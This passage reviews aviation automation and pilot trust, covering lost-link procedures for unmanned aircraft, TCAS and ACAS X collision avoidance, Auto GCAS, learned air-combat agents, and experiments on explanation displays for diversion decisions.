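RTCA, a US body that writes aviation standards, published standard procedures in 2023. An arriving aircraft should fly to the last point controllers cleared it to, complete its standard arrival route if it is already on one, then fly to the start of the approach in its flight plan and land. Unmanned Airspace reports that the group behind these procedures started from the principle that aircraft should appear predictable to pilots and controllers. An ICAO proposal builds on the rules for ordinary aircraft that lose radio contact, because controllers already know what to expect from those rules.

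*Validation of Unmanned Aircraft Systems Contingency Procedures and Requirements* (Thompson, Sollenberger and colleagues, 2020) reports what controllers told an FAA research team they wanted to know when an unmanned aircraft lost its link. They wanted to know where the aircraft would go, how soon it would turn, and what it would do if the link did not return. They also wanted the code to indicate that the link had failed. Knowing why it had failed would not have told them any of this.

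The team then simulated such failures with controllers who manage traffic between airports. After the aircraft sent the code, the controllers waited one or four minutes for its route. They received the route on paper, through their computer system or by voice from the remote pilot. The aircraft made its first turn two or four minutes later.

Controllers could accept a four-minute wait for the route, though they preferred one minute. They said they needed at least four minutes between getting the route and the first turn. When they had only two minutes, they often failed to enter the new route into the computer before the aircraft turned. They strongly preferred to receive the route automatically.

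Thompson and colleagues recommend that controllers receive the route within two minutes and that the aircraft not turn for at least four minutes after that. At 160 knots, an aircraft flies 16 nautical miles in six minutes. These intervals are far longer than the few seconds a pilot may have to recover from low speed, because controllers have to move other traffic before the aircraft turns.

A separate FAA simulation of traffic near an airport tested lost-link routes based on modified instrument procedures. Controllers rated these routes, which were much like those they already worked with, as effective.

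### When the agreed route is not enough

An aircraft on an agreed route is predictable, but the route may still be a poor one. Sakakeeny and colleagues simulated cargo aircraft flying to Fort Worth Alliance Airport through recorded traffic from one morning in January 2022. They sent 11 aircraft along each of nine routes, ten minutes apart, and counted the other aircraft that each one came too close to. The recorded flights could not react, so each count is the number of aircraft that controllers or other pilots would have had to move.

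Under the standard procedure, aircraft from Shreveport flew straight across the busy airspace around Dallas and over its main airport. The researchers also tried a detour around that airspace.

| Route from Shreveport | Median conflicts, 3-mile separation | Median conflicts, 5-mile separation |
|---|---|---|
| Normal flight plan | 5 | 7 |
| Standard lost-link route | 6 | 8 |
| Detour | 3 | 4 |

The standard route was easy to predict but had twice as many conflicts as the detour. Engineers can make the detour equally predictable by publishing it in advance, so in this case controllers can have both predictability and fewer conflicts. But somebody has to find a suitable route for each busy area. According to the ICAO proposal, its default procedure may not suit these areas.

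Standard rules for remotely piloted aircraft are still incomplete. The FAA's *Section 5. 14 CFR Part 91, UAS Operations* says that lost-link procedures vary by type of aircraft and that controllers must have the information in its simplest form. Diotalevi's *Report of the IFATCA Representative on the ICAO Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems* (2026) says that an ICAO panel approved its remaining rules in March 2026. ICAO's Air Navigation Commission has recommended postponing the operating rules for these aircraft until November 2030. Diotalevi, who represents a federation of controllers' associations on the panel, adds that delays in the radio link may force controllers to keep remotely piloted aircraft further from other traffic.

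Designers can have a learned controller follow an agreed route. If it does so closely enough, air traffic controllers don't need to know anything about its weights or training. A learned planner that chose a new diversion after the link failed would be much harder to deal with, even if it found a better airport. The remote pilot couldn't find out its choice, so air traffic controllers would have to infer the destination from the aircraft's movements on radar.

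The agreement also helps only the people who know about it. A pilot flying by sight may get no help from controllers in staying clear of other traffic, and may never hear that a nearby drone has lost its link. That pilot has to judge the drone's path by watching it, so a clear early turn could help more than a published route.

Even controllers who know the route can't predict everything the aircraft will do. Diotalevi explains that the aircraft's detect-and-avoid system, which steers it away from nearby traffic, stays active after the link fails. The aircraft may therefore leave the agreed route when another aircraft comes close, including a fighter sent to intercept it, and the fighter pilot can't tell from the published route which way it will turn.

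## Collision avoidance and air combat systems that act in seconds

When a detect-and-avoid system diverts an uncrewed aircraft from its agreed route, everyone nearby has only seconds to react. Pilots have flown with similar automation for decades. Airliners carry equipment that commands a climb or descent away from another aircraft, and some fighters pull up automatically just before they would hit the ground. Learned agents have also begun to fly fighters in practice combat. These systems are a hard test of the argument that operators with little time need to predict what automation will do but don't need to know why.

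| System | Source of its behaviour | Who flies the manoeuvre |
|---|---|---|
| TCAS II, on airliners | Rules that engineers wrote | Usually the pilot |
| ACAS Xa, its successor | A table that a computer optimised | Usually the pilot |
| Neural versions of ACAS Xu, for uncrewed aircraft | Networks trained to copy an optimised table | The remote pilot or the autopilot |
| Auto GCAS, on fighters | Rules that engineers wrote | The automation |
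| Agents on the X-62A and Gripen E | Reinforcement learning in simulation | The automation |

### How ACAS X replaces rules with costs

At least 25,000 aircraft carry TCAS II, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, according to EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Guide* (2025). TCAS II estimates how soon another aircraft will be closest and how far away it will be then. If both numbers are small, it calculates what would happen if the pilot climbed or descended after a five-second delay. It picks the direction that gives more separation, then the gentlest rate of climb or descent that gives enough. Engineers added many more rules to allow for sensor errors and differences between pilots.

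ACAS X works differently, as Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos (2012), in *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, explain. Engineers write a model of how aircraft and pilots are likely to move, and they assign costs to events. A near collision has a very large cost and an advisory a small one. Reversing an advisory or demanding a steeper climb costs extra. A computer then works backwards to find the cheapest advisory for every situation:

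1. It divides the possible positions and speeds of the two aircraft into as many as 10 million states.
2. It starts at the moment of a possible collision and gives a very high cost to the states in which the aircraft collide.
3. It moves back one time step. For each state and each advisory, it uses the model to calculate how likely each next state is, averages the costs of those states and adds the cost of the advisory.
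4. It stores the cheapest advisory for each state, then moves back another step.

In symbols, the cost *J* of a state *s* is

*J*(*s*) = min over *a* of [ *c*(*s*, *a*) + Σ *P*(*s′* | *s*, *a*) × *J*(*s′*) ]

Here *c*(*s*, *a*) is the cost of issuing advisory *a*, and *P*(*s′* | *s*, *a*) is the probability that state *s′* comes next. This calculation, called dynamic programming, took about ten minutes on a desktop computer and produced a table of about 300 megabytes. In flight, the system estimates both aircraft's positions and speeds every second, looks up the costs, adjusts them for conditions such as low altitude, and selects the action with the lowest cost, which is often to do nothing.

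The table contains behaviour that nobody explicitly specified. When two aircraft in level flight are at nearly the same height, ACAS X may wait before issuing an advisory, which surprised many people who had worked on TCAS for years. A simplified example with invented numbers shows why waiting can carry a lower expected penalty. Suppose the penalty is 10,000 for a collision, 10 for an advisory and 50 for a reversal.

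- **Advise a climb now.** Half the time this is the right direction, and a 0.1 percent risk of collision remains, for a cost of 10 + 10 = 20. Otherwise the system has to reverse the advisory and the risk is 0.4 percent, for a cost of 10 + 50 + 40 = 100. The average is 60.
- **Wait three seconds.** In 30 percent of cases the aircraft drift apart and need no advisory, with a 0.05 percent risk and a cost of 5. In the rest, the system can now see which direction is right, and the risk is 0.2 percent, for a cost of 10 + 20 = 30. The average is 22.5.

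An engineer who studies the cost function can explain why an advisory is delayed, but a pilot who expects one as soon as the aircraft converge will find it late.

A computer calculated the ACAS X table from a model and penalties that people had specified, without training on examples or by trial and error. "Optimised" is therefore a more accurate description than "machine learning", the term used in MGHPCC's *ACAS X*, a page from a Massachusetts computing centre. Because people specified the assumptions, engineers can trace odd behaviour to one of them. In early simulations, for instance, ACAS X issued over a third more advisories than TCAS on approaches to parallel runways, because its model did not include such approaches. For a pilot, the table is much like a learned controller because, although it is deterministic, it has no written rules to study to learn when an advisory will come.

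### What pilots can and can't anticipate

A traffic advisory usually comes first. The pilots typically hear "Traffic, traffic" 20 to 48 seconds before the two aircraft are closest, and the other aircraft's symbol turns yellow or amber. They look for the aircraft but must not manoeuvre. If the danger continues, a resolution advisory such as "Climb, climb" typically follows 15 to 35 seconds before the closest point. The symbol turns red, and the vertical speed display shows which rates to fly and which to avoid.

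Pilots have to start responding to an advisory within five seconds, or within two and a half if the system reverses or strengthens it. They normally disconnect the autopilot and follow the command even if an air traffic controller has told them to do the opposite. Only a danger to the aircraft justifies ignoring the command, and warnings of a stall, wind shear or the ground take priority. EUROCONTROL says that pilots should not try to judge whether an advisory is necessary, because nobody can do so reliably before analysing the recorded data.

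The display partly explains a command by showing which aircraft is the threat, but it doesn't show why climbing is better than descending. Pilots manage without that explanation because they have practised a response to each of a small set of commands. They can predict what their aircraft will do once they follow "Climb, climb", but they can't reliably predict whether or when they will hear it.

A traffic advisory only weakly predicts a resolution advisory, the command that may follow it. Airline data suggest that short- and medium-haul aircraft get a traffic advisory about every 14 flights but a resolution advisory only about every 3,000, so fewer than one traffic advisory in 200 leads to a command. The traffic advisory is still useful because it makes the crew look and prepare.

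ACAS Xa, the version for large crewed aircraft, keeps nearly all of TCAS II's commands and requires the same responses, but its timing differs. In simulations, it issued resolution advisories in 85 percent of very close encounters, compared with 97 percent for TCAS II. The encounters in which ACAS Xa issued no advisory involved aircraft converging very slowly, and safety did not decline in the simulations. A pilot used to TCAS II might still think the new system had failed. ACAS Xa also gave less than five seconds' notice before a command, or none, in 104 encounters with aircraft that had no collision avoidance system, compared with 71 for TCAS II.

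EUROCONTROL therefore wants training to cover the differences in timing and alert types. Pilots need to know that a late advisory can be deliberate, but they don't need the cost table to learn this. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's guidance *GM1 SPO.OP.205 Airborne collision avoidance system (ACAS)* says that deficient crew training had been blamed for several problems when airlines first introduced collision avoidance systems.

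### Building acceptability into the costs

The developers of ACAS X treated pilots' acceptance as something to optimise. They tried to reduce reversals and advisories that make an aircraft cross the other's altitude, because these can confuse pilots or make them distrust the system when the need isn't obvious. Over six rounds, experts reviewed simulated encounters and asked for changes. In one encounter, TCAS commanded a descent through the other aircraft's altitude and then reversed to a climb. ACAS X issued only "Do not descend", and the crew probably didn't intend to descend.

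The model also assigns probabilities to a wide range of pilot response delays, so the advisories don't depend on every pilot reacting in exactly five seconds. This is a limited form of the mutual predictability that Klein and colleagues wanted, since the designers have allowed for what the pilot may do.

European validation gave broadly good results. Over 12 million simulated flight hours, ACAS Xa reduced resolution advisories from 1,624 to 638 and improved safety by 16 to 24 percent when pilots followed the advisories. Evaluators also compared it with TCAS II on ten high-priority acceptability criteria. It was at least partly within the limits on seven, at least partly outside them on two, and not significantly different on the last. These results come from model encounters and recorded radar data, so they measure how often ACAS Xa would do things that pilots tend to dislike, not how real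 crews would react to it.

In-service monitoring has so far covered TCAS II. Europe approved ACAS Xa in March 2025, but a month later EUROCONTROL still could not say when the first equipped aircraft would fly there. In radar records of TCAS II covering about 9 million flight hours, EUROCONTROL found roughly one resolution advisory per 7,250 hours. Eight seconds after an advisory, pilots were following it correctly in only 55 percent of the cases assessed. In the rest, they responded too weakly, too strongly, in the wrong direction or not at all.

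The 45 percent figure includes weak responses, which are not refusals. EUROCONTROL attributes ignored advisories and responses in the wrong direction mainly to pilots who misread or misheard the advisory, followed a controller's instruction instead, or relied on their own judgement of the traffic. Many advisories also seem unnecessary. Most occur in the last 2,000 feet before an aircraft levels off at its assigned height, because the system has no information that the autopilot is about to level off.

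Changes to commands and to the aircraft's behaviour have addressed some of these problems without explaining the commands to pilots. An older version of TCAS announced "Adjust vertical speed, adjust" to command a slower climb or descent. Some pilots did the opposite, and a study of French airspace found 15 such cases in 2004 and 2005. The next version replaced the phrase with "Level off, level off". The designers accepted that this sometimes demands a larger change than necessary, because the command is clear and pilots already know the manoeuvre. Airbus has also introduced a function that slows the climb or descent after a traffic advisory to reduce unnecessary commands.

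Explanation matters more before the flight than during an advisory, when a crew has no time to learn why it should obey. In 2002 the collision avoidance systems on two aircraft over Überlingen in Germany told one crew to descend and the other to climb. The first crew descended as commanded, but the second followed a controller's instruction to descend, and 71 people died in the collision. A pilot who has learned that the two systems coordinate their commands understands why disobeying one can be worse than having no system. EUROCONTROL publishes bulletins that use real events to teach this.

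### Neural networks that copy the table

ACAS Xu, the version for larger uncrewed aircraft, adds commands to turn. Its table is too large for current aircraft computers. In *Policy Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian, Lopez and colleagues studied ways to shrink such tables. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2018) describes neural networks trained to reproduce one. The researchers divided the table into parts and trained a small network for each. In simulations, the networks performed as well as the original table.

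*MUC-G4* (2025) tests a verification method on a well-known set of 45 of these networks. Each network takes five inputs, including the distance to the other aircraft and both aircraft's speeds, and scores five options: no action, a weak turn to either side (1.5 degrees per second), or a strong turn to either side (3 degrees per second). Each has six hidden layers with 300 units in total. If each layer has 50 units, a network has about 13,300 parameters and the whole set has about 600,000, which take up only 2.4 megabytes at four bytes each.

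The networks have to preserve the order of the table's scores as well as their approximate values. Suppose the table gives a left turn a score of 10.0 and a right turn 10.4, where lower is better. If a network calculates 10.3 and 10.1, each error is only 0.3, but the network chooses the wrong turn. In another state, where the scores are 10 and 50, an error of 5 would not change the choice. The researchers therefore trained the networks to keep the table's best advisory while approximating its values.

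For these networks, unlike most learned controllers, engineers have a complete set of right answers in the table and can check a network against every entry. Between entries they need other methods, such as bounds on the network's sensitivity. A remote pilot doesn't need to know whether an advisory came from the table or a network, as long as the two agree and the pilot has trained for the advisories.

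ACAS Xu has no traffic advisories, but it gives an earlier alert that normally leaves the remote pilot time to ask a controller for a new route. If a command to manoeuvre follows, the aircraft can carry it out automatically in some installations, so the pilot may not have to respond. A related system for small drones is designed on the assumption that the automation starts manoeuvring within one second, compared with five to ten seconds for a pilot's first response. With so little time, a remote pilot mainly needs to know beforehand that the drone may turn or climb without permission.

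### How Auto GCAS decides to pull up

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) protects fighter pilots who lose consciousness or become disoriented. It predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it began a recovery now, and compares this path with a stored map of the terrain. When the path is about to touch the ground, the system takes control, levels the wings and pulls up at 5 g, then returns control to the pilot. The automation is conventional, because engineers chose the manoeuvre and the rule that starts it.

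Suppose an aircraft is diving at 30 degrees and 250 metres per second (about 486 knots), so it is descending at 125 metres per second. If it pulls up at 5 g immediately and keeps a constant speed, it loses about 210 metres before it is level. By this rough calculation, the automation can wait until about 1.7 seconds before the aircraft would hit the ground. To act one second earlier, it would have to start the pull-up at about 335 metres.

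Developers used test flights to find out how early the automation could act without annoying pilots. Pilots flew towards the ground under different conditions, pulled up when they reached their limit of comfort, and then rated their anxiety. In one example, a pilot who pulls up two seconds before the last possible moment does so at 460 metres, so automation that waits until 335 metres won't interfere. The developers use the term "nuisance budget" for the interval between the point where pilots stop regarding an automatic recovery as a nuisance and the point where the recovery would only just clear the ground.

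The system's behaviour is easy for pilots to learn because it should act only after an alert pilot would already have pulled up. They don't need to know how it calculates the recovery path. On the head-up display, two arrow-like chevrons move towards each other as the aircraft approaches the point of automatic recovery and meet when recovery is about to begin.

Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, surveyed and interviewed 15 experimental test pilots. The pilots' most important reason for trusting the system was that it avoided false alarms. They had also seen how reliable it was in testing. Its design goal was to prevent about 98 percent of the crashes it targets. The pilots said the chevrons helped them anticipate the recovery, and they liked that the pull-up matched their own training.

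The study gathered opinions and didn't measure how accurately pilots could predict a recovery. Test pilots also see far more recoveries than other pilots do, and the air force laboratory behind the study had helped develop the system. Pilots in ordinary squadrons may depend more on the system's reputation. Ho, Sadler and colleagues' interviews with F-16 pilots for *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (2017) covered stories and reputation, among other topics.

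Lyons and colleagues also warn that the preview could encourage risk-taking. A pilot who can see exactly how much margin remains might fly closer to the ground, relying on the automation as a backup. Better predictability could make flying more dangerous, although the interviews didn't test this.

An unconscious pilot cannot use a preview or an explanation. *Auto-GCAS Saves Unconscious F-16 Pilot* (Jackman, 2016) reports one such rescue, then considered the fourth confirmed save. Lockheed Martin, which helped develop the system, now credits it with saving 13 pilots in 12 events on its *Auto GCAS* page. Pilots can turn the system off, so their earlier decision to leave it on mattered. In Wright-Patterson Air Force Base's *711 HPW researches Human-Machine Trust*, Lyons recalls that pilots initially disliked a system that took full control. They had plenty of time on the ground to hear how it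 worked and see it demonstrated, so an explanation could affect whether they left it on.

### Learned agents in air combat

The agents on the X-62A, a modified F-16, are fully learned. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* reports that they learned to dogfight from "billions" of simulations, not from reports of pilots' engagements. According to DARPA, they flew against a human-piloted F-16 in 2023 and 2024.

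Safety pilots on board could disengage the agent independently, and Edwards Air Force Base says that they never had to during the dogfights. FlightGlobal reports that Frank Kendall, then secretary of the US Air Force, flew in the aircraft in May 2024, and that neither he nor the safety pilot touched the flight controls. This is evidence that the agents flew safely under the test conditions, but not that anyone on board could predict the next turn. A safety pilot may leave the agent in control simply because the aircraft is high enough and far enough from its opponent.

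The safety pilot probably needs a forecast that the agent will stay outside a minimum distance from the other aircraft. If the agent begins to break that limit, the pilot can take over without working out why. Knowing the agent's tactical reason would not help. Two fighters 600 metres apart and closing at 500 metres per second would meet in 1.2 seconds. At four words a second, the pilot could read fewer than five words before then, with no time left to act.

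The US Test Pilot School has also studied how far pilots trust an agent to dogfight while they manage the wider battle. Defence Connect describes a simulator event meant to gauge the "alignment" between pilots and agents, and plans for further flights in the X-62A. Trust ratings alone wouldn't show whether pilots can anticipate the agent, so researchers would also have to ask pilots to predict what it will do.

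The agents' tasks expanded to include intercepts in 2026, but the public evidence about what pilots can anticipate has grown more slowly. Officials have stressed that safety pilots didn't have to intervene in the dogfights, and the outcomes of the fights remain classified.

In Sweden, Saab (2025) announced three flights in which Centaur, an agent from the German company Helsing, controlled a Gripen E fighter. The first was on 28 May 2025 and the third on 3 June, when Centaur faced a Gripen D with a human pilot. Centaur manoeuvred the Gripen E and cued its pilot to fire simulated weapons. GovConExec, citing Helsing, reports that the company trained Centaur by reinforcement learning over more than 500,000 flight hours, or about 57 years of continuous flying.

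According to Airframer, a safety pilot was on standby, and the third flight varied the speeds, angles and starting positions to test how well Centaur adapted. The same variation would be a good test of how well the pilot can predict Centaur's actions. Shephard Media's *Saab and Helsing hail world-first as Gripen E aircraft flies with ‘Centaur’* reports instead that the first two flights took place in a simulator and that a pilot followed Centaur's commands in the third. Saab's own announcement is the better source, but the difference matters because a pilot who carries out each command knows it before the aircraft moves, while one who only supervises may not know it until the aircraft turns.

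Centaur fought beyond visual range, where there is more time than in a dogfight. Two aircraft 60 kilometres apart and closing at 600 metres per second would take 100 seconds to meet. A pilot cued to fire might have time to read a short reason, such as "target turning away, in range", and compare it with the sensor display. The case against explanations is therefore weaker for a firing cue at long range than for a turn in a dogfight, even if the same agent produces both.

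In air combat, an agent that its own pilot can predict by watching it may also be predictable to the opponent, a problem airliners don't have. A cockpit display that previews the agent's next turn would avoid this, because the opponent can't see the display. Pilots could also review recorded engagements after landing, when they have time to ask why the agent turned one way.

### What pilots accept without reasons

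Evidence from collision avoidance suggests that pilots can act on a command without a full explanation and without being able to predict it. Airline pilots often can't foresee a resolution advisory, and they are not supposed to check whether it is right, but they know what each command means, how quickly to respond and which warnings override it. A rule requiring them to predict every advisory would exclude a system that greatly reduces the risk of collision.

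Pilots can reasonably follow a system's commands without checking them only if others have already tested the system. ACAS Xa went through millions of simulated flight hours, and Auto GCAS through a long flight-test programme. Even so, pilots face the consequences of any remaining errors. TCAS II occasionally mistakes its own aircraft's signal for another aircraft at the same position, and the crew then follows a command to avoid a threat that doesn't exist. The crew might notice that no traffic advisory came first, but they have no reliable way to identify the fault in time.

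Pilots also have practical reasons to accept interruptions from these systems. Resolution advisories are rare and last 25 seconds on average, and Auto GCAS takes control only briefly. Both use manoeuvres that pilots already know. Frequent unnecessary alerts give pilots more reason to doubt the next one, so developers worked hard to reduce them. The test pilots' trust in Auto GCAS depended more on the lack of false alarms than on any explanation of how it works.

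These conditions don't carry over easily to a learned controller that flies a whole approach or dogfight. It acts continuously, so the pilot can't treat its actions as rare events and practise a response to them. It may also combine turns and speed changes in ways that no pilot has rehearsed. Designers could add a simpler system that can take control from it, much as Auto GCAS can take control from a human pilot. The pilot might still be unable to predict the learned controller's next turn, but would know that the simpler system will level the wings and pull up before the aircraft reaches the ground.

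## Experiments with explanation displays for pilots

Most experiments with explanation displays for pilots concern diversions, in which the crew must choose an airport for an emergency landing. Crews often have several minutes for this choice, whereas they must obey "Climb, climb" within five seconds, too soon to read a reason first. *Resilience Through Appropriation* (Zhang, Storath and colleagues, 2023) uses the case of Hapag-Lloyd flight 3378 to show that a poor choice can be disastrous. After the aircraft left Crete for Hanover, its landing gear did not fully retract, and it burned more fuel than planned. The captain passed up nearby Zagreb, tried to reach Vienna and crash-landed short of the runway.

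In these experiments, the automation recommends an airport and the pilot decides. The results show how explanations affect the way pilots judge advice, which is a different task from supervising a controller that is flying the aircraft.

### A percentage or a reason

NASA's Emergency Landing Planner searches for routes to nearby runways and estimates the risk of each from the weather, the terrain and the runway. In an early trial, it generally helped pilots make faster and better decisions in very poor weather. But the display did not make the risk clear, and many pilots preferred a long runway even when a shorter one had better wind and weather. Those who made this mistake tended to crash in the simulator.

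Ho, Koltai and Johnson (2014), in *An Experimental Study of the Effect of Transparency on Pilot Trust*, tested whether more information would help. Twelve airline pilots each used three versions of the display:

- a basic version with the route, runway, weather and airport facilities
- a version that added the chance of landing at the first attempt, such as 34 percent
- a version that added both the percentage and reasons, for example that the crosswind was too strong

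A pilot who can't land on the first attempt can usually go around, so a figure of 34 percent did not mean a 66 percent chance of a crash.

Pilots trusted the planner most when it showed reasons and least in its basic version. Their judgements of each option's safety also agreed more closely with the planner's when they saw reasons. In both cases, only the difference between these two versions was statistically significant. Workload did not differ detectably. All 12 pilots preferred the version with reasons, and one said it had helped him catch something he would have missed.

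Greater trust in the planner is an improvement only when it is warranted. In half of the scenarios, pilots had information that the planner lacked, such as that a passenger was ill. Pilots ranked the options using all the information they had. The researchers compared these rankings with the planner's, and also pooled all the pilots' rankings as a rough standard of good judgement. In the table, 1 means that two rankings have the same order and 0 means that they are unrelated.

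| Comparison | Basic | Percentage | Percentage and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the planner, same information | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| With the planner, pilots knew more | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.42 |
| With the pooled ranking, pilots knew more | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.48 |

When pilots had information that the planner lacked, seeing its reasons seems to have moved them towards its ranking and away from the ranking that pilots as a group preferred. Ho and colleagues suggest that the explanations may have been too convincing. The differences could be due to chance, and the scenarios also varied. But the risk is plausible, because even a faithful explanation covers only what the system considered, and the planner had not taken the sick passenger into account.

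The pilots worked through slides at their own pace, so the trial doesn't show whether they would have read the reasons in a hurry.

### The same planner under time pressure

In *Effects of Transparency on Pilot Trust and Agreement* (2016), Sadler, Battiste and colleagues tested a later version of the planner in a simulated ground station. Twelve pilots, 11 of them with more than 10,000 flight hours, each had to divert six aircraft per scenario under time pressure. The best option offered at least an 80 percent chance of landing at the first attempt for three of the aircraft, and between 40 and 65 percent for the other three.

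The three versions of the display were much the same as before. Pilots could always look up the weather and charts behind a recommendation, or ask the planner about other airports. They checked the weather or charts for 62 to 65 percent of recommendations with the basic version, and for 28 to 44 percent with the versions that showed the percentage, with or without reasons. The next table shows how often they looked for another option.

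| Best available option | Basic | Percentage | Percentage and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 74% | 38% | 37% |
| High risk | 73% | 76% | 78% |

When the risk was low, pilots checked much less if they were shown the percentage. Adding reasons had almost no further effect on what they did, but their trust was highest when reasons were shown. Pilots can therefore feel more trust without acting differently.

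The paper's abstract says that pilots followed more recommendations as the display became more informative, but the effect was not statistically significant. Pilots seemed to accept the planner's risk estimates but not that it had found the safest airport. When the estimated risk was high, they kept looking for a safer airport, although by the planner's calculation there wasn't one.

The planner always recommended the option it had calculated to be best, so the experiment doesn't show whether checking less was safe. An overly optimistic percentage would probably have reduced checking just as much.

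Sadler and colleagues also suggest that an operator with little time may need only the proposed action and its expected outcome, and that giving a reason could cause a harmful delay. Their results fit the first suggestion, since the percentage is a forecast of the outcome. They did not report decision times, so the suggestion about delay remains untested.

After the trial, one pilot suggested an improvement to how the planner chose airports, but his suggestion was effectively the method it already used. He had seen the reasons for about a dozen recommendations but had not worked out the planner's strategy.

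### Recommendations, hints or both

In the largest of these experiments, Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Recommendations*, had 32 professional pilots make diversion decisions in a desktop simulator of an Airbus A320. Each flew alone, with a tablet that listed nearby airports and their weather, runways and distance. The researchers divided them into four groups of eight:

- **Table only.** The tablet listed the information without comment.
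- **Recommendations.** Once an emergency began, the tablet recommended up to three airports. Yellow and red highlights showed which criteria an airport barely met or failed.
- **Hints.** The tablet highlighted possible problems throughout the flight but never recommended an airport.
- **Both.** Pilots saw hints in normal flight and recommendations in an emergency.

The highlights partly explained the recommendations. Nobody saw recommendations without highlights, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the recommendations from that of their explanation.

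Each pilot faced an engine failure after leaving Geneva, a passenger's heart attack over the sea, and the closure of Hamburg airport an hour before landing there. In the last scenario, the tablet recommended Hanover. But the system did not account for traffic, and other flights bound for Hamburg would also divert to Hanover and fill it up. The researchers had told pilots that the system used only the information shown in the table.

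| Group | Chose Hanover without considering traffic | Time saved after engine failure, compared with table only |
|---|---|---|
| Table only | 1 of 8 | – |
| Recommendations | 6 of 8 | 85 seconds |
| Hints | 4 of 8 | 99 seconds |
| Both | 3 of 8 | 119 seconds |

Recommendations clearly made pilots more likely to overlook the traffic. The increases in the other two groups could be due to chance, but the groups were too small to rule out a real effect. After the engine failure, the time savings were statistically significant for hints and for hints and recommendations together, and just short of significance for recommendations alone.

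In the most urgent scenario, the heart attack, neither recommendations nor hints alone made pilots detectably faster than the plain table, because most pilots just checked the nearest airport, Casablanca. Pilots with both recommendations and hints decided 82 seconds faster than pilots with recommendations alone, though the statistical evidence for this difference is weak. Six of the eight pilots with both already had an airport in mind and took the recommendation as confirmation. Pilots who saw only recommendations had to start evaluating Casablanca when its name appeared.

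This result fits the premise that people in a hurry rely on what they already expect, and it suggests that a display can build those expectations before an emergency. The preparation was less useful in the other scenarios. The aircraft travelled a long way during the several minutes pilots spent dealing with the failed engine, and the Hamburg closure was not the kind of emergency they had planned for.

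Hints could also mislead. The system marked slightly wet runways in red, including Berlin's. Pilots with the plain table dismissed the wet runway in a few words or didn't mention it. Many pilots with highlights found the red hard to ignore, even though they considered the runway safe. One said the red was why he had looked at Hanover.

### What pilots want to know about advice

In interviews after the 2024 experiment, 30 of the 32 pilots said the main benefit was having the information in one place. Seventeen found recommendations helpful or wanted them added, while 11 rejected them or found them unhelpful. Nobody rejected the hints. A pilot who had used the hints felt that "I'm using the system, not that the system is using me." Another worried that a pilot who tried to check everything would "need ages to figure it all out".

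Few pilots asked about the system's reasoning. Three asked why it had recommended a particular airport, and four asked how it weighted the criteria. But 17 asked what its figures covered, for example whether the fuel remaining at an airport included the final reserve. In the Hamburg scenario, too, knowing what the system left out would have been more useful than knowing why it favored Hanover.

The earlier finding that pilots reject checking every recommendation comes from the same research group's 2023 interviews. Zhang and colleagues showed eight experienced pilots two mock-ups, one that ranked airports and one that gave hints. They then asked what the pilots would do if the system had missed an important fact, such as a new no-fly zone.

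Several pilots objected to having to think about this at all during an emergency. One said such a system "occupies me more than making the decision myself". Seven of the eight said they would use the system only if they could rely on it. But six said they would double-check its output, and five said they would make their own decision first.

These answers are compatible if pilots want to learn how reliable the system is before an emergency, through training and everyday use, and then treat its advice as a second opinion. If so, a display that requires the pilot to work out how far to trust each recommendation comes too late. But the pilots had only watched a demonstration on a video call, and people don't always behave as they expect to.

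### Evidence for and against each option

An explanation attached to a recommendation usually justifies it. Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, argues against this approach because people often ignore such explanations or become too confident after reading them. Miller proposes "evaluative AI", in which the system rules out unlikely options and then gives evidence for and against any option the user wants to consider, without necessarily recommending one.

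Miller's example is a doctor examining a skin lesion that could be any of seven conditions. The system highlights the three most plausible. If the doctor selects one kind of cancer, the display might show that the lesion's colour and bleeding support this diagnosis and that its asymmetric shape counts against it. Miller cites a study of trainee anaesthetists in which those who quickly formed a view and then looked for evidence against it made the best decisions.

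One way to calculate such evidence is to give each observation *e* a weight for a hypothesis *h*:

weight = log₂ [ *P*(*e* | *h*) / *P*(*e* | not *h*) ]

In the earlier example of a controller that lowers the nose when a sensor indicates a stall, the pilot has to decide whether the stall is real. Suppose a second sensor also indicates a stall, which is eight times as likely if the stall is real, so its weight is +3. The airspeed looks normal, which is four times as likely if the alarm is false, so its weight is −2. The total is +1, which doubles the odds of a real stall. A pilot who had thought a real stall and a false alarm equally likely should now put the chance of a real stall at two in three. Adding the weights is valid only if the two observations are independent given whether the stall is real.

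Experiments on evaluative AI have had conflicting results. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) used weights of this kind and found that people made more accurate decisions and followed wrong advice less often than when they were given recommendations, but rejected good advice slightly more often. *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) found no improvement in decisions, because people looked at the evidence only superficially. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) adds that weighing evidence takes more mental effort, so people may prefer a simple recommendation.

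Time would also limit the method in a cockpit. Listing three points for and three against each of three airports, at four words a point, would take 72 words, or 18 seconds of reading at four words a second. That is acceptable for most diversions. The two observations about the stall would take perhaps two seconds to read, but the pilot would still have to act on odds of two to one. The method also wouldn't have solved the problem in the Hamburg scenario, because a system that ignores traffic can't list it as evidence against Hanover.

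Zhang and colleagues think that evaluative AI suits decisions in which the main difficulty is comparing hypotheses, as in medical diagnosis, but the pilots in their 2024 experiment had more difficulty collecting the information.

### Remote operators of several vehicles

Many displays for remote operators follow a model by Chen and colleagues, based on Endsley's three levels of situation awareness. The model divides information about an automated agent into what the agent is doing, why, and what the operator should expect next. *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016) applied the model to a task in which one person directs several unmanned vehicles of different kinds.

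In Mercado's experiment, reasons helped people judge the agent's advice, and information about uncertainty helped further. But reasons had hardly any effect on what pilots did in the NASA trial under time pressure. The results may differ because the agent in Mercado's experiment was sometimes wrong, so people had errors to catch.

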